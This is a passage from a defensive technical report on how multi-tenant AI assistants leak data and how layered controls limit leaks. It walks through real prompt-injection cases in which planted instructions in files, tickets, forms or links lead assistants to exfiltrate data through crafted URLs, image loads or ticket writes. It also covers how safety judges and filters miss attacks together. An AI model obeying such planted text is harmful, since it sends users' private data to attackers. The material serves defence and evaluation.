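Arceo and Narsing say zero leakage is guaranteed under four assumptions. The first is that the login service assigns each user to the right company. If it doesn't, the filter works correctly but searches the wrong company's documents. This can happen when a contractor leaves Alder for Birch and keeps the same account, when the service infers the wrong company from an email address, or when a thief logs in with a Birch employee's password and is treated as that employee.

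The second assumption is that every document has the right owner label and keeps it. If a support agent files a Birch ticket under Alder, every Alder user can find it, but Birch's users cannot. If the agent marks it as shared, all customers can read it. Some documents have no single owner, such as a report by the firm's staff comparing how Alder and Birch use the product.

OGX attaches the label when a document enters the store, and each chunk inherits it. Chunks therefore keep their owner when the program splits the document, but a wrong label also spreads to every chunk. The filter can't detect a wrong label because it has no other information about the owner. The firm could look for errors by comparing each ticket's label with the account that submitted the ticket. Documents without a label are easier to handle, because OGX denies access unless a rule permits it.

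Labels can also become outdated, for example if Alder sells a division to Birch along with its support history. Kim and Choe note that an index with access rights built into its structure becomes outdated when those rights change, while a search that reads the current rights for each query reflects the change immediately. A firm that keeps copies of a document in several indexes has to update or remove every copy.

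A correctly labelled document can still be unsafe to read. In case 2, an outsider plants a ticket among Birch's documents, and the filter lets it through because the ticket does belong to Birch.

The guarantee also requires the database to apply the filter correctly. A software update could change how the database treats a condition, or a programmer could misspell the name of the label. OGX therefore checks the results again after the search, so a faulty filter causes no leak as long as the second check works. But both checks rely on the same labels, so a misfiled Birch ticket passes both.

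The remaining assumption is that the model may leak any text it receives, so the program must separate the tenants' data before it assembles that text. A developer breaks this rule by giving the model tickets from both companies and telling it to use only Alder's, because the separation then depends on the model refusing to reveal the other company's tickets. A developer can also break the rule by accident, because document search isn't the only way text reaches the model.

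### Text that bypasses the filter

Conversation memory is one such route. The outside accountant who works for both Alder and Birch might ask about Alder's charges and then switch to Birch in the same conversation. Alder's figures are still in the conversation when the model drafts a letter to Birch. The new search was correctly limited to Birch's documents, but that doesn't remove text the assistant fetched earlier.

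The same thing can happen within one company. If an Alder employee loses access to personnel complaints at noon, a complaint the assistant retrieved that morning may still be in the conversation. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing conversations by tenant and checking authorisation at every turn. For this to work, the program has to check passages already in the conversation as well as new search results, or start a fresh conversation when the user's access changes. The check is harder when OGX shortens a long conversation by having a model summarise it, because a sentence in the summary may combine several documents with different access rules.

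Memory that lasts beyond one conversation can carry instructions as well as data. *Systematization of Knowledge* describes how, when an assistant keeps shared state, text planted in one session can affect later ones and spread a problem from one user's work to others. If Alder and Birch shared such a memory, a planted ticket could reach Alder's users without appearing in their search results.

A shared search cache can leak data even more directly. To save time, some assistants store answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning. "Why did our March bill go up?" has almost the same vector whether it comes from Alder or Birch. If the cache doesn't separate answers by company, the Birch clerk gets an answer based on Alder's tickets, and the permission filter never runs because no search takes place. As with cached tool results, the program has to store each answer under the tenant's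 name. It should also separate answers by user role, or a clerk could receive one prepared for a manager.

Training could also leak data between tenants. If the firm trained the shared model on old tickets from both customers, an Alder user might obtain details about Birch without any document search. Arceo and Narsing note that a separate model for each tenant would solve the problem, but consider it too expensive at scale. The firm can avoid the problem more cheaply by not training the shared model on customers' tickets.

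### A separate model for each tenant

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter separation in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*. The tenants were the human resources, finance and research departments of an imaginary company. Each had its own running copy of a language model, its own conversation memory and its own vector store with separate login details. The "burn-after-use" feature deletes uploaded documents and conversations when a session ends.

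The researchers asked each department's assistant for other departments' secrets, such as salaries or budget plans. They report that no prompt succeeded, but do not say how many they tried. Like the zeros in OGX, this result follows from the design, because a model cannot reveal salaries it has never received. Both systems stopped leaks through prompts, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer separate models for preventing them. Separate models help with leaks that a search filter doesn't cover, such as those through shared caches or training on one customer's data.

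They also cost far more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the hardware for one copy of a large model can cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. They suggest separating tenants with software on shared hardware, which is cheaper, but the separation then depends on correct configuration again.

The successful attacks bypassed the model. In 35 attempts using guessed or leaked passwords, the researchers got into two of the departments' databases. They also found leaked data in two of 20 log entries visible to a tenant. Logs can contain pieces of users' questions or document vectors, and the departments' systems all wrote to shared logs. The researchers combine the two results into a "defense success rate" of 92%, which is hard to interpret because one test counted attempted break-ins and the other counted log entries. The firm would need stronger passwords and would have to keep customers'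 text out of the shared logs, since buying more copies of the model would not fix either problem.

The deletion mechanism was less reliable than the separation. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.75%, based on four figures:

| Threat | Failures |
|---|---|
| The user's program crashes during deletion | 3 of 30 |
| The network or server fails during deletion | 4 of 30 |
| The deletion timer runs late or not at all | 2 of 10 |
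| Someone captures the screen | 50%, an assumption |

The researchers did not measure the last figure, and it lowers the average considerably. In the three measured tests, deletion worked in 61 of 70 attempts, or 87%. The tests covered crashes, lost connections and frozen programs, so the failure rate in everyday use depends on how often these faults occur.

A file that should have been deleted leaks only if someone gains access to it. But a firm that promises its customers deletion needs a more dependable method than the one in these tests, where the user's program asked the server only once to delete the data. If the connection failed, the server never received the request and kept the data. The program could instead repeat the request until the server confirms it, and the server could delete old sessions on its own schedule.

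## Theft of a customer's own data and control of what leaves the system

Tenant filters stop case 1 because the attacker and the invoices belong to different companies. In case 2, the planted ticket and the invoices both belong to Birch, and a Birch employee asks about the invoices, so the document search and the invoice tool correctly allow every read. The model's context then contains Birch's figures alongside an instruction to send them to a stranger.

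The filters still limit the loss, because the attacker can take only what this employee could open. Alder's invoices stay out of reach, and so do any Birch records that the employee isn't allowed to read. The attacker can steal the rest only if the data can leave the system.

### Three boundaries

People use "data leak" for data that crosses any of three boundaries, and each needs its own check.

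| Boundary | Example of a leak | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Between tenants | An Alder user receives Birch's invoice | Tenant filters in the tools and the document search |
| Between users of one tenant | A Birch clerk receives a personnel complaint meant for managers | Rules about what each person or role may read |
| Between the organisation and the outside world | A stranger with no account receives Birch's invoice | Controls on outgoing data |

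A firm can secure one boundary completely without making the others any safer. If the support firm gave Birch its own servers, database and model, no Alder user could reach Birch's records, but the planted ticket would still work. If the firm instead blocked every outgoing connection, an unfiltered invoice tool could still show Birch's invoices to an Alder user in an ordinary reply.

The boundary between colleagues is the easiest to overlook because both have valid accounts at the same company. It is harder to defend when they use the assistant together.

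### Conversations with several participants

An assistant usually checks whether the person using it may read a document. In *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that this check is not enough when somebody else will receive the result. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in the email tells her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose the matching day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant searches her mailbox with her permissions, finds a figure of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice notices nothing odd in the draft and sends it, which reveals the figure to Bob.

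Such a channel carries little information. A choice among 31 days conveys at most log₂ 31, or about 5, bits, which is enough for a revenue figure in whole millions but far too little for an invoice. Longer messages can carry more.

Alice's manager might send an email asking for the same figure, and the assistant should then provide it. The wording of a request therefore can't settle whether to answer it, so Bhatt and colleagues base the decision on who will receive the answer. Let A(d) be the set of people who may read document d, and let P be everyone who takes part in the interaction, including the recipients of a message. The program may then give the model only these documents:

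{ d : P ⊆ A(d) }

Bob is not allowed to read the revenue report, so the program leaves it out of the model's input, and the model cannot encode a figure it never received. The same rule covers documents that several people edit. Without it, a Birch clerk could hide an instruction in a shared document, to be triggered when a manager asks the assistant to improve the text. The assistant would search with the manager's access and might write details of a personnel complaint into a page the clerk can read. Controls on outgoing connections would not stop this, because no data would leave Birch.

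The drawback is that each extra participant can shrink the set of usable documents but never enlarge it. When one of them is an outsider, little remains except public material and documents already shared with that person. Bhatt and colleagues ease this restriction by letting Alice consent to the use of a restricted document if she reviews the draft before it goes out. This brings back human judgement in a more useful form, because a question such as "Use the revenue report in a reply to Bob?" would alert Alice to a problem she could not find by reading "7 May".

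In case 2, the rule works only if the program knows who the recipients are. The Birch employee appears to be alone with the assistant, so P contains one person, who is allowed to read the invoices. If the employee asked the assistant to reply to the ticket, the ticket's author would join P and the program would withhold the invoices. A web request to the attacker's server has no declared recipient, so it needs a separate control.

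Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to training. A company may give a trained model only to people who can read every document used to train it. Suppose all 30 people at Birch can read 100 documents, while five managers can read those and 900 more. A model for everyone could be trained on the 100 documents, and a model for the managers could be trained on all 1,000. One way to choose between them is to count the permitted pairs of person and document, which gives 30 × 100 = 3,000 for the first model and 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 for the second. Finding the best group exactly is computationally hard in general, so the researchers try each existing access list as a candidate. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's own documents. The method depends on accurate access lists, which Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong or change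 after training.

### What failed in commercial assistants

Security researchers have demonstrated thefts like case 2 in several widely sold products. Two demonstrations involved Rovo, the assistant from the software company Atlassian. Rovo searches Jira, where companies track work as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep documents.

The security company PromptArmor published the first in August 2026. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo does so, but also adds the tickets and documents it has found to a web address belonging to the attacker and opens that address. The attacker reads the data in the server's log. When the user returns to the chat, they find sensible suggestions about the tickets and no trace of the theft. PromptArmor notes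 that an outsider's support ticket could also carry the instructions.

Administrators could not prevent this by turning off web search. Rovo used a separate function to open pages, and PromptArmor found that the switch left that function active. No code checked whether the model had put the address together itself.

Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo*, a help page for administrators, describes two switches, one for web search and one that controls whether Rovo can open public web pages at all. From that description, the second switch should block the route PromptArmor used, but PromptArmor reports testing only the search switch. Atlassian also warns that a connected tool may keep working when web access is off.

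The Hacker News (2026) clarifies two claims in PromptArmor's report. PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but the victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request. The attack needs no separate approval before the data leaves. PromptArmor also describes theft "across an Atlassian tenant", but the attacker gets only what the signed-in user can read. The attack therefore breaks only the boundary with the outside world, not the other two.

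The security company Varonis found the second Rovo flaw. When a victim clicked a link, Rovo opened with the attacker's instructions already entered and ran them with the victim's permissions. The stolen data left the system in the address of an image. Atlassian changed its servers so that such links no longer worked. This closed one way of delivering instructions to Rovo, but neither Varonis nor Atlassian has reported whether the change affected the page-opening function.

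An earlier demonstration against Atlassian is the closest match to case 2. Willison describes how researchers at the security company Cato attacked Atlassian's MCP server, which connects outside AI applications to Atlassian's products. An outsider submits a support ticket with hidden instructions, and an employee uses an assistant to process it. The assistant then writes internal data into the same ticket, where the outsider can read it without needing a server to receive it. Atlassian warns customers who connect such assistants that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

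Controls on outgoing data failed together in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email, calendars and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot's search page accepted a question inside a link and treated it as a request from whoever clicked. An attacker could use such a link to make Copilot find an email and put its subject line, which might contain a security code, into the address of an image.

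Microsoft had two ways to stop the image from loading. The first converted the reply into plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The second was a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but Microsoft's search engine Bing was. One of Bing's functions would contact an outside address on request, so Bing's servers delivered the data to the attacker.

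Varonis writes that the theft needed all three faults, so correcting any one of them would have stopped this attack. Microsoft confirms the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, in its official notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), but describes it only as a command injection that lets an attacker obtain information and does not identify which of the faults it corrected. Another Copilot flaw, also exploited through a specially made link, was patched in August, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

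In April 2026 the security company Capsule Security described flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, two products that companies use to build their own assistants. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that both products let an attacker deliver instructions through a form. A company might put such a form on its website to collect enquiries, so an assistant that processes the answers reads text from strangers, much as the support assistant does when it reads tickets. The instructions could override the assistant's intended task and make it send company data to the attacker's server.

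MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, the official record for the Copilot Studio flaw, includes Microsoft's confirmation that an attacker could view sensitive information without a login. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with Microsoft's 6.5 for the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The ratings behind the two scores differ only in that the Microsoft 365 attack needs a click from the victim, while the Copilot Studio attack needs no user action.

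| Flaw | State of the fix | Evidence of attacks on real victims |
|---|---|---|
| Rovo, instructions in content | None confirmed by 8 August 2026, more than two months after PromptArmor's report to Atlassian | None in PromptArmor's report |
| Rovo, instructions in a link | Atlassian fixed it on 8 July 2026, and the finder checked the fix | None in Varonis's report |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft announced a full fix on 4 June 2026 | Microsoft lists it as not exploited |
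| Copilot Studio | Patched | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" |
| Agentforce | Patched, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) | None in OECD's summary |

These entries show that researchers could steal data in tests, and they contain no sign that criminals did. They are weaker evidence that nobody did, because a company would probably have to search its logs of outgoing requests to discover such a theft. In all of these attacks, the assistant reads records that its user is allowed to read, and in the first Rovo attack the chat looks normal afterwards.

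### Filters on the assistant's output

Firms have five main controls on outgoing data. Each of them has a cost, and each leaves some exit routes open.

| Control | Main cost | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Slower replies and some wrongly blocked answers | Reworded or encoded data, and anything sent before the filter runs |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Some useful websites become unreachable | Data sent through a permitted site or written into a ticket |
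| Blocking automatic image loading | No pictures from outside sites | Data in links and tool calls |
| User confirmation | Interruptions | Disguised data, and data on routes that need no approval |
| Tracking private data | Fewer completed tasks and more work to set up | Data with the wrong label, and data on routes the tracker does not cover |

An output filter checks the model's text before the program displays or sends it. Some filters search for exact secrets, and some for patterns such as card numbers. Others use a model to judge the text, so they have the same weaknesses as injection detectors. The filter that Deep and colleagues tested blocked copies of the system prompt throughout 15,000 attacks, but the support firm cannot list every invoice in advance the way it could list a password.

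The program could instead remember each invoice that a tool returns during the conversation and search everything the model writes for its contents. This would catch an invoice copied into a web address. But the employee asked about the invoice, so the same figures belong in the reply. The filter therefore needs separate rules for text sent to the employee and text sent elsewhere. Bhatt and colleagues criticise existing filters for ignoring the recipient's permissions, and add that no search for sensitive text will find a revenue figure hidden in "7 May".

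A filter also has to check the output that carries the data, and do so before the data leaves. In the first Rovo attack, the data left through a tool call, so a filter on the visible reply would have missed it. Microsoft's filter checked the right text but ran too late. Varonis advises developers to clean the text when it is displayed. The program could also hold back the reply until the filter finishes, but users would then wait for the whole answer instead of reading it as it appears.

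### Limits on connections and images

An assistant's data can leave through the firm's servers, where tools usually run, or through the user's browser, which loads images and opens links. The firm can restrict its servers to a list of approved addresses and send the browser a similar list, known as a content security policy. Each list restricts only the system it applies to, so the browser's list would not have stopped Rovo's page-opening tool, and Microsoft's list did not restrict Bing's servers.

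The Bing case also shows that approving a site means approving everything it can do. Varonis recommends reviewing the list of approved sites for any that fetch addresses supplied by their users. The same caution applies to sites where an outsider can read what the assistant writes. The support firm has to let its assistant reach the ticket system, so such a list would not prevent the theft that Cato demonstrated. To prevent it, the program would have to control which tickets the assistant may write to and what it may put in them.

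PromptArmor's finding about Rovo suggests a narrower rule for assistants that need the web. The tool could open an address only if the user typed it or a search returned it in exactly that form. The model could then read pages but could not attach Birch's data to an address. Addresses inside tickets or uploaded files should not count as approved. This rule would block some legitimate uses, such as filling in a form on a public website, where the program has to build a new address from the user's answers.

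The support assistant answers questions from manuals, tickets and invoices, so it probably doesn't need web access. Blocking web access in a product like Rovo, which many companies use for many purposes, would remove features that customers pay for.

Blocking automatic image loading is less disruptive, since most answers need no outside images. The firm can still display diagrams from its manuals if it stores them on its own servers. Data can still leave through links, as Willison (2025) describes in writing about EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The program can remove links to unknown sites or show the full address before opening one, though few employees would recognise a disguised invoice number in a long address.

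A firm should check what a switch does before relying on it. Rovo's search switch is one example. The Hacker News, citing Atlassian's documentation, reports another in which blocking Rovo for one Jira product leaves Rovo's chat and search available as long as any other Jira product on the site still has Rovo enabled. The support firm could test its own settings by asking the assistant to open a harmless page on a server the firm controls, then checking whether the server received a request.

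### Asking the user first

In case 2 the user is honest, so asking before data leaves can stop the theft if the request gives the user enough information to decide. An employee can't judge "Allow the assistant to continue?" but might be able to judge a request that shows the full destination and the exact data. Program code should produce that description, because a model that has followed the planted ticket could write a misleading one. Even then, people who receive many requests tend to accept most of them, so the firm should ask for confirmation only when an action would send data to somebody new.

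A confirmation step also works only if a person gives the confirmation. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click was genuine. Another extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, and as critical for users who had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, because Claude could then read the data without alerting them.

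The links in the Copilot and second Rovo attacks had a similar weakness. The victim clicked only to open a page, but the program treated the click as permission to run whatever the link contained. If the program instead loaded the question into the chat box and waited for the user to send it, the victim would at least have a chance to read it.

### Tracking data from source to exit

The controls above examine data at the exit, when the program may no longer know where it came from. Tracking systems attach that information when the data enters and keep it attached while the assistant works. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built one such system, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In case 2 it would work like this:

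1. A planning model reads only the employee's question and writes a short program: find the tickets about March, fetch the March invoice, write an explanation and show it to the employee.
2. A second model reads the tickets and extracts what the program needs. It cannot call any tools.
3. Ordinary code runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the code compares the labels with the firm's rules. It can block the call or ask the user.

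The planted ticket cannot add an email step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before the system opened the ticket. The ticket can still corrupt the explanation, for example by giving a false reason for the increase.

The labels matter when the employee's own request involves sending something. Let R(x) be the set of people who may read a value x. If the assistant writes a text z from an invoice x and a ticket y, then only people who may read both may read the result:

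R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The program may send z to a group T only if everyone in T is allowed to read z, that is, T ⊆ R(z). If the employee asks for a summary to be sent to the address in the ticket, the code blocks the email because the summary inherits the invoice's label and the outsider is not among the invoice's readers.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of office tasks, such as handling email and making payments, in which some of the material contains planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without the defence. The planning model cannot write the steps in advance for some tasks, such as when the user asks the assistant to "do what this email asks". The test used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write better plans. CaMeL also needs extra model calls and requires the firm to write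 rules for every tool, which the percentages don't measure.

Bhatt and colleagues object that the attack on Alice still works against CaMeL, because she asked for a reply to Bob, so searching her mailbox and drafting a message are both part of a legitimate plan. They add that hidden encoding can defeat CaMeL's rules. That is true of rules that inspect a message's wording, but less convincing for rules that rely on labels. A draft that the model wrote after reading the revenue report inherits the report's label, which does not include Bob, whatever date the draft proposes. The objection has more force if the program responds by asking Alice for approval, since she may look at "7 May" and approve it. It also holds if the assistant adds documents from her mailbox to the model's text without labelling them.

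FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, lets the planning model keep making decisions as results arrive. Every piece of data carries two labels, which record whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Once the planning model has read an untrusted ticket, the code treats its next tool calls as possibly the attacker's and refuses those with serious consequences. To keep useful functions available, FIDES can store the ticket where the planning model cannot read it and have a separate model answer a narrow question about it. FIDES is a more selective version of the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. The assistant can still combine a ticket with an invoice for the employee, but it cannot send the result to a stranger.

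Both systems protect only the outgoing channels where their code runs. If the program checks tool calls but passes the final reply to a browser that loads outside images, an image address can carry labelled data past the tracker. The firm has to treat displaying an image as an outgoing request or block outside images separately. Private data can also leak through less obvious signals, such as the number of harmless requests a program makes, if that number depends on the data.

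No system can decide for Birch how to label its data. When an employee uses the assistant to answer an outsider's ticket, the outsider is a legitimate recipient, and a helpful answer may need internal data such as a delivery date. Someone at Birch has to mark delivery dates as readable by the customer concerned. If they save time by marking whole order records that way, the tracker will let the assistant send out everything else in them too.

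## How much protection several layers add

A support firm that adopts all the defences described so far has a refusal rule, a tenant filter in each tool, a separated document search and some control over outgoing data. Security engineers call this defence in depth. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Every layer misses some attacks.
2. Different layers miss different attacks.
3. An attack has to get past every layer.

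Suppose the layers' misses are also independent, meaning that one layer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The share of attacks that gets past all of them is then the product of their miss rates:

P = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through one attack in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give the same formula and complain that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

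Refusal rules and detectors miss some attacks, but a miss rate describes a tenant filter less well. With a working filter, the invoice tool never gives Birch's invoices to Alder. If a programmer forgot to add the filter to the refund tool, an attacker who finds the gap can use it again and again. A 1% chance that the firm made this mistake is therefore not the same as a 1% success rate for attacks. A refusal rule is useful when the filter is missing, because it may hold off some attackers until the firm notices.

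### Rules and judges miss different attacks

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different layers miss the same actions. The test used 560 actions that an AI assistant might propose and that a safety check should block, such as deleting a company's live database. One layer was a set of 174 rules, which are text patterns that ordinary code compares with the proposed action. The other four layers were judges, which are language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it.

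The rules missed 13.4% of the actions. Two of the judges, both Claude models, missed 10.5% each.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.1 |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3 |

The rules and the judge together did about as well as the formula predicts. The two judges together did much worse than it predicts, because one judge missed 29 of the 59 actions that the other missed.

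The last column is Yang's measure of how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(m₁ × m₂). If two layers are independent, P equals g², so n is 2. If they have the same miss rate and miss exactly the same attacks, P equals g, so n is 1. For the rules and the judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, and n is ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer.

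This measure describes overlap, not strength. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of attacks would score 2 and still let 81% through.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A pair of judges, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, scored 1.26, about the same as two Claude models.

The value of extra judges also depended on what happens when an unsure judge sends an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. When Yang counted this as a miss, all four judges together missed 19 actions, while the rules with any single judge missed between 7 and 14. When Yang counted it as a catch, the four judges missed 5, because at least one had asked for a human review of the other 14. The first count applies to a firm with nobody to answer those requests.

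Improving one layer does not necessarily improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for review as misses. But the rules and three judges together caught no more actions than before, because the judges already caught the ones the new rules covered. The support firm therefore can't infer how much a detector would add from a vendor's figure for how many attacks the detector catches alone.

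The rules' good result depends heavily on familiar test cases. Their developers had tuned them on some of the actions and added rules after seeing failures on others. The rules missed 29 of the 473 actions in those two groups, or 6%. They missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%, in a third group that covered areas such as cloud accounts and software deployment. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what another layer misses, even if the two fail independently. Every layer missed most of the risky commands in a set collected by another team, and the misses of the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

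Yang also does not claim to have shown that the rules and judges are independent. With only seven joint misses, 2.1 is a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5.

The test had no adaptive attacker, which matters more for data theft. If an attacker drew attempts at random from Yang's 560 actions, they would need about 6 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against one judge, 13 against two judges, and 55 against the rules and a judge. But an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of the 174 patterns, leaving only the judge to stop it.

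### Why failures coincide

Two judges can miss the same attacks without sharing any flaw, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose one attack in five is hard, and each judge misses half of these but only 0.6% of the rest. Each judge then misses 10.5% of all attacks. Even if the judges decide independently on each attack, a quarter of the hard attacks get past both, so together they miss about 5.0% of all attacks. This is close to the 5.2% that Yang measured, and more than four times the 1.1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

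Yang could not determine how much of the real overlap came from difficulty. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a version of the formula that allows for overlap:

P = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The correlation r between two layers' misses is 0 if the misses are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. For Yang's two judges, r is about 0.43, which makes the rate at which both miss 4.1 percentage points higher than the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

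Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreaks, not prompt injection. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and tested each one separately on 100 harmful requests, using an attack that adapted to the safeguard. They also ran the attack three times against the model with no safeguard. The same requests tended to succeed each time, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. The correlation between any two safeguards was at most 0.026 higher than this.

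The researchers then adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Among the six weaker safeguards, this removed 71% of the average correlation, so most of the overlap came from the requests rather than from similarities between the safeguards. Two products that a firm layers together can therefore work in quite different ways and still fail on the same difficult attacks.

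Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards in combination.

| Safeguards around Vicuna-7B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker safeguards | 65% |
| The six together, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| The six together, measured | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% |
| All seven together | 2.3% |

The researchers arrived at the 47% prediction by counting the requests on which all six safeguards had failed when tested separately. The prediction therefore accounted for overlap in the safeguards' failures, but it was still too optimistic. They also tested four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

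The guard model provided nearly all the protection, and the difference between 3.0% and 2.3% is too small to show that the other six layers added anything. But a second type of attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time, so a firm that relied on the first test alone would have greatly overestimated the guard model's protection.

### Layers on different routes

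Multiplying miss rates makes sense only for layers that the same attack has to pass. The support firm's defences guard against different losses, so some of them have no effect on a given attack.

| Layer | Case 1: Alder user asks for Birch's invoices | Case 2: planted ticket sends Birch's data out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rule | Stops some attempts | Stops some attempts |
| Tenant filter in the invoice tool | Stops every attempt through that tool, if it works | Allows the read, because the employee is from Birch |
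| Tenant-separated retrieval | Stops every attempt through the document search, if it works | Allows the read, for the same reason |
| Control on outgoing data | Does nothing, because the data leaves in an ordinary reply | Stops the theft on the routes it covers |

Suppose the firm assumes each of the four layers misses 10% of attacks and multiplies the rates to get a combined miss rate of one in 10,000. In case 2, the tenant filter and the separated search both miss 100% of attacks, so the combined rate becomes 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the ticket uses an exit route that the fourth layer doesn't cover, only the refusal rule is left and the rate is 10%.

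In case 1, a sound tenant filter cuts the invoice tool's miss rate to zero, so further layers cannot lower it. However, Birch's data can also reach the Alder user through the document search, and the attacker needs only one open route. The risks of faulty code on different routes therefore add up instead of multiplying. If the invoice tool and the document search each have an independent 2% chance of a faulty filter, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. Each new tool that needs a filter adds another place for a mistake.

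Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the same point with a calculation for an insurance company's assistant. They chose the detection rates themselves, so the results only show how the arithmetic works. For a direct injection, they assume the model refuses 60% of attempts, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 6% get through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). For an indirect injection, the input filter barely helps because the retrieved document doesn't pass through it, and 42% of attempts get past all three layers. That share falls to 4.2% only when a separate model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text.

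Their third example is a request for documents that the user may not read. All three layers let every such request through, because its wording does not look like an attack. Access control on the documents reduces the share that gets through to 2%, whereas it would have stayed at 100% if the firm had bought two more filters instead.

### Combinations that researchers have tested

Two studies tested layered defences against prompt injection directly. The first, *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), ran the AI assistant OpenClaw on a real server with working email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. The researchers placed instructions to do things such as forward a summary of private emails in emails, files, web pages and group chats. When the assistant used GPT-5.3-Codex, 46 of the 169 attacks (27.2%) succeeded.

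They then added two layers of code. The first searched text for known signs of injection before the model read it. The second checked each tool call against a set of rules, then allowed it, blocked it or held it for a person to approve. With both layers in place, none of the 169 attacks succeeded. In a separate test with ordinary tasks, the rules blocked one of 899 tool calls and held eight for approval.

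This is a strong result for the combination, but Zhao and colleagues report only the joint effect of the two layers, so it doesn't show that two were better than one. Many of the attacks posed as checklists or earlier approvals, which a search for known phrases could easily miss, so the check on tool calls probably stopped most of the attacks. The researchers also wrote seven of that check's rules for the resources that their attacks targeted, and they tested the defence with only one model. The figure of zero is correct only if the person would have rejected the attacks that the program held for approval.

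Without the defence, all 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against each of the five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted most of the other attacks. OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in a group chat as coming from the user. Changing the model could not correct this fault, because the label left any model little basis for distinguishing those messages from the user's own.

The second study, *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), tested three layers in a customer-support chatbot that retrieves documents. One layer screens the user's message, another scans the retrieved documents and labels them as untrusted, and the last checks the reply. The researchers tested every combination of layers on three models, so their results allow a direct test of the product formula.

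That test has to start from the undefended attack success rate of 71.4%, because the other attacks fail even with no defence. Message screening alone reduces the rate to 44.2%, so it lets through 62% of the attacks that would otherwise work (44.2 / 71.4). Multiplying 71.4% by this share for each layer in a combination gives the success rate to expect if the layers work independently.

| Layers | Measured attack success rate | Expected if independent |
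|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | |
| Message screening | 44.2% | |
| Document labelling | 51.8% | |
| Reply checking | 38.6% | |
| Screening and labelling | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Screening and reply checking | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Labelling and reply checking | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

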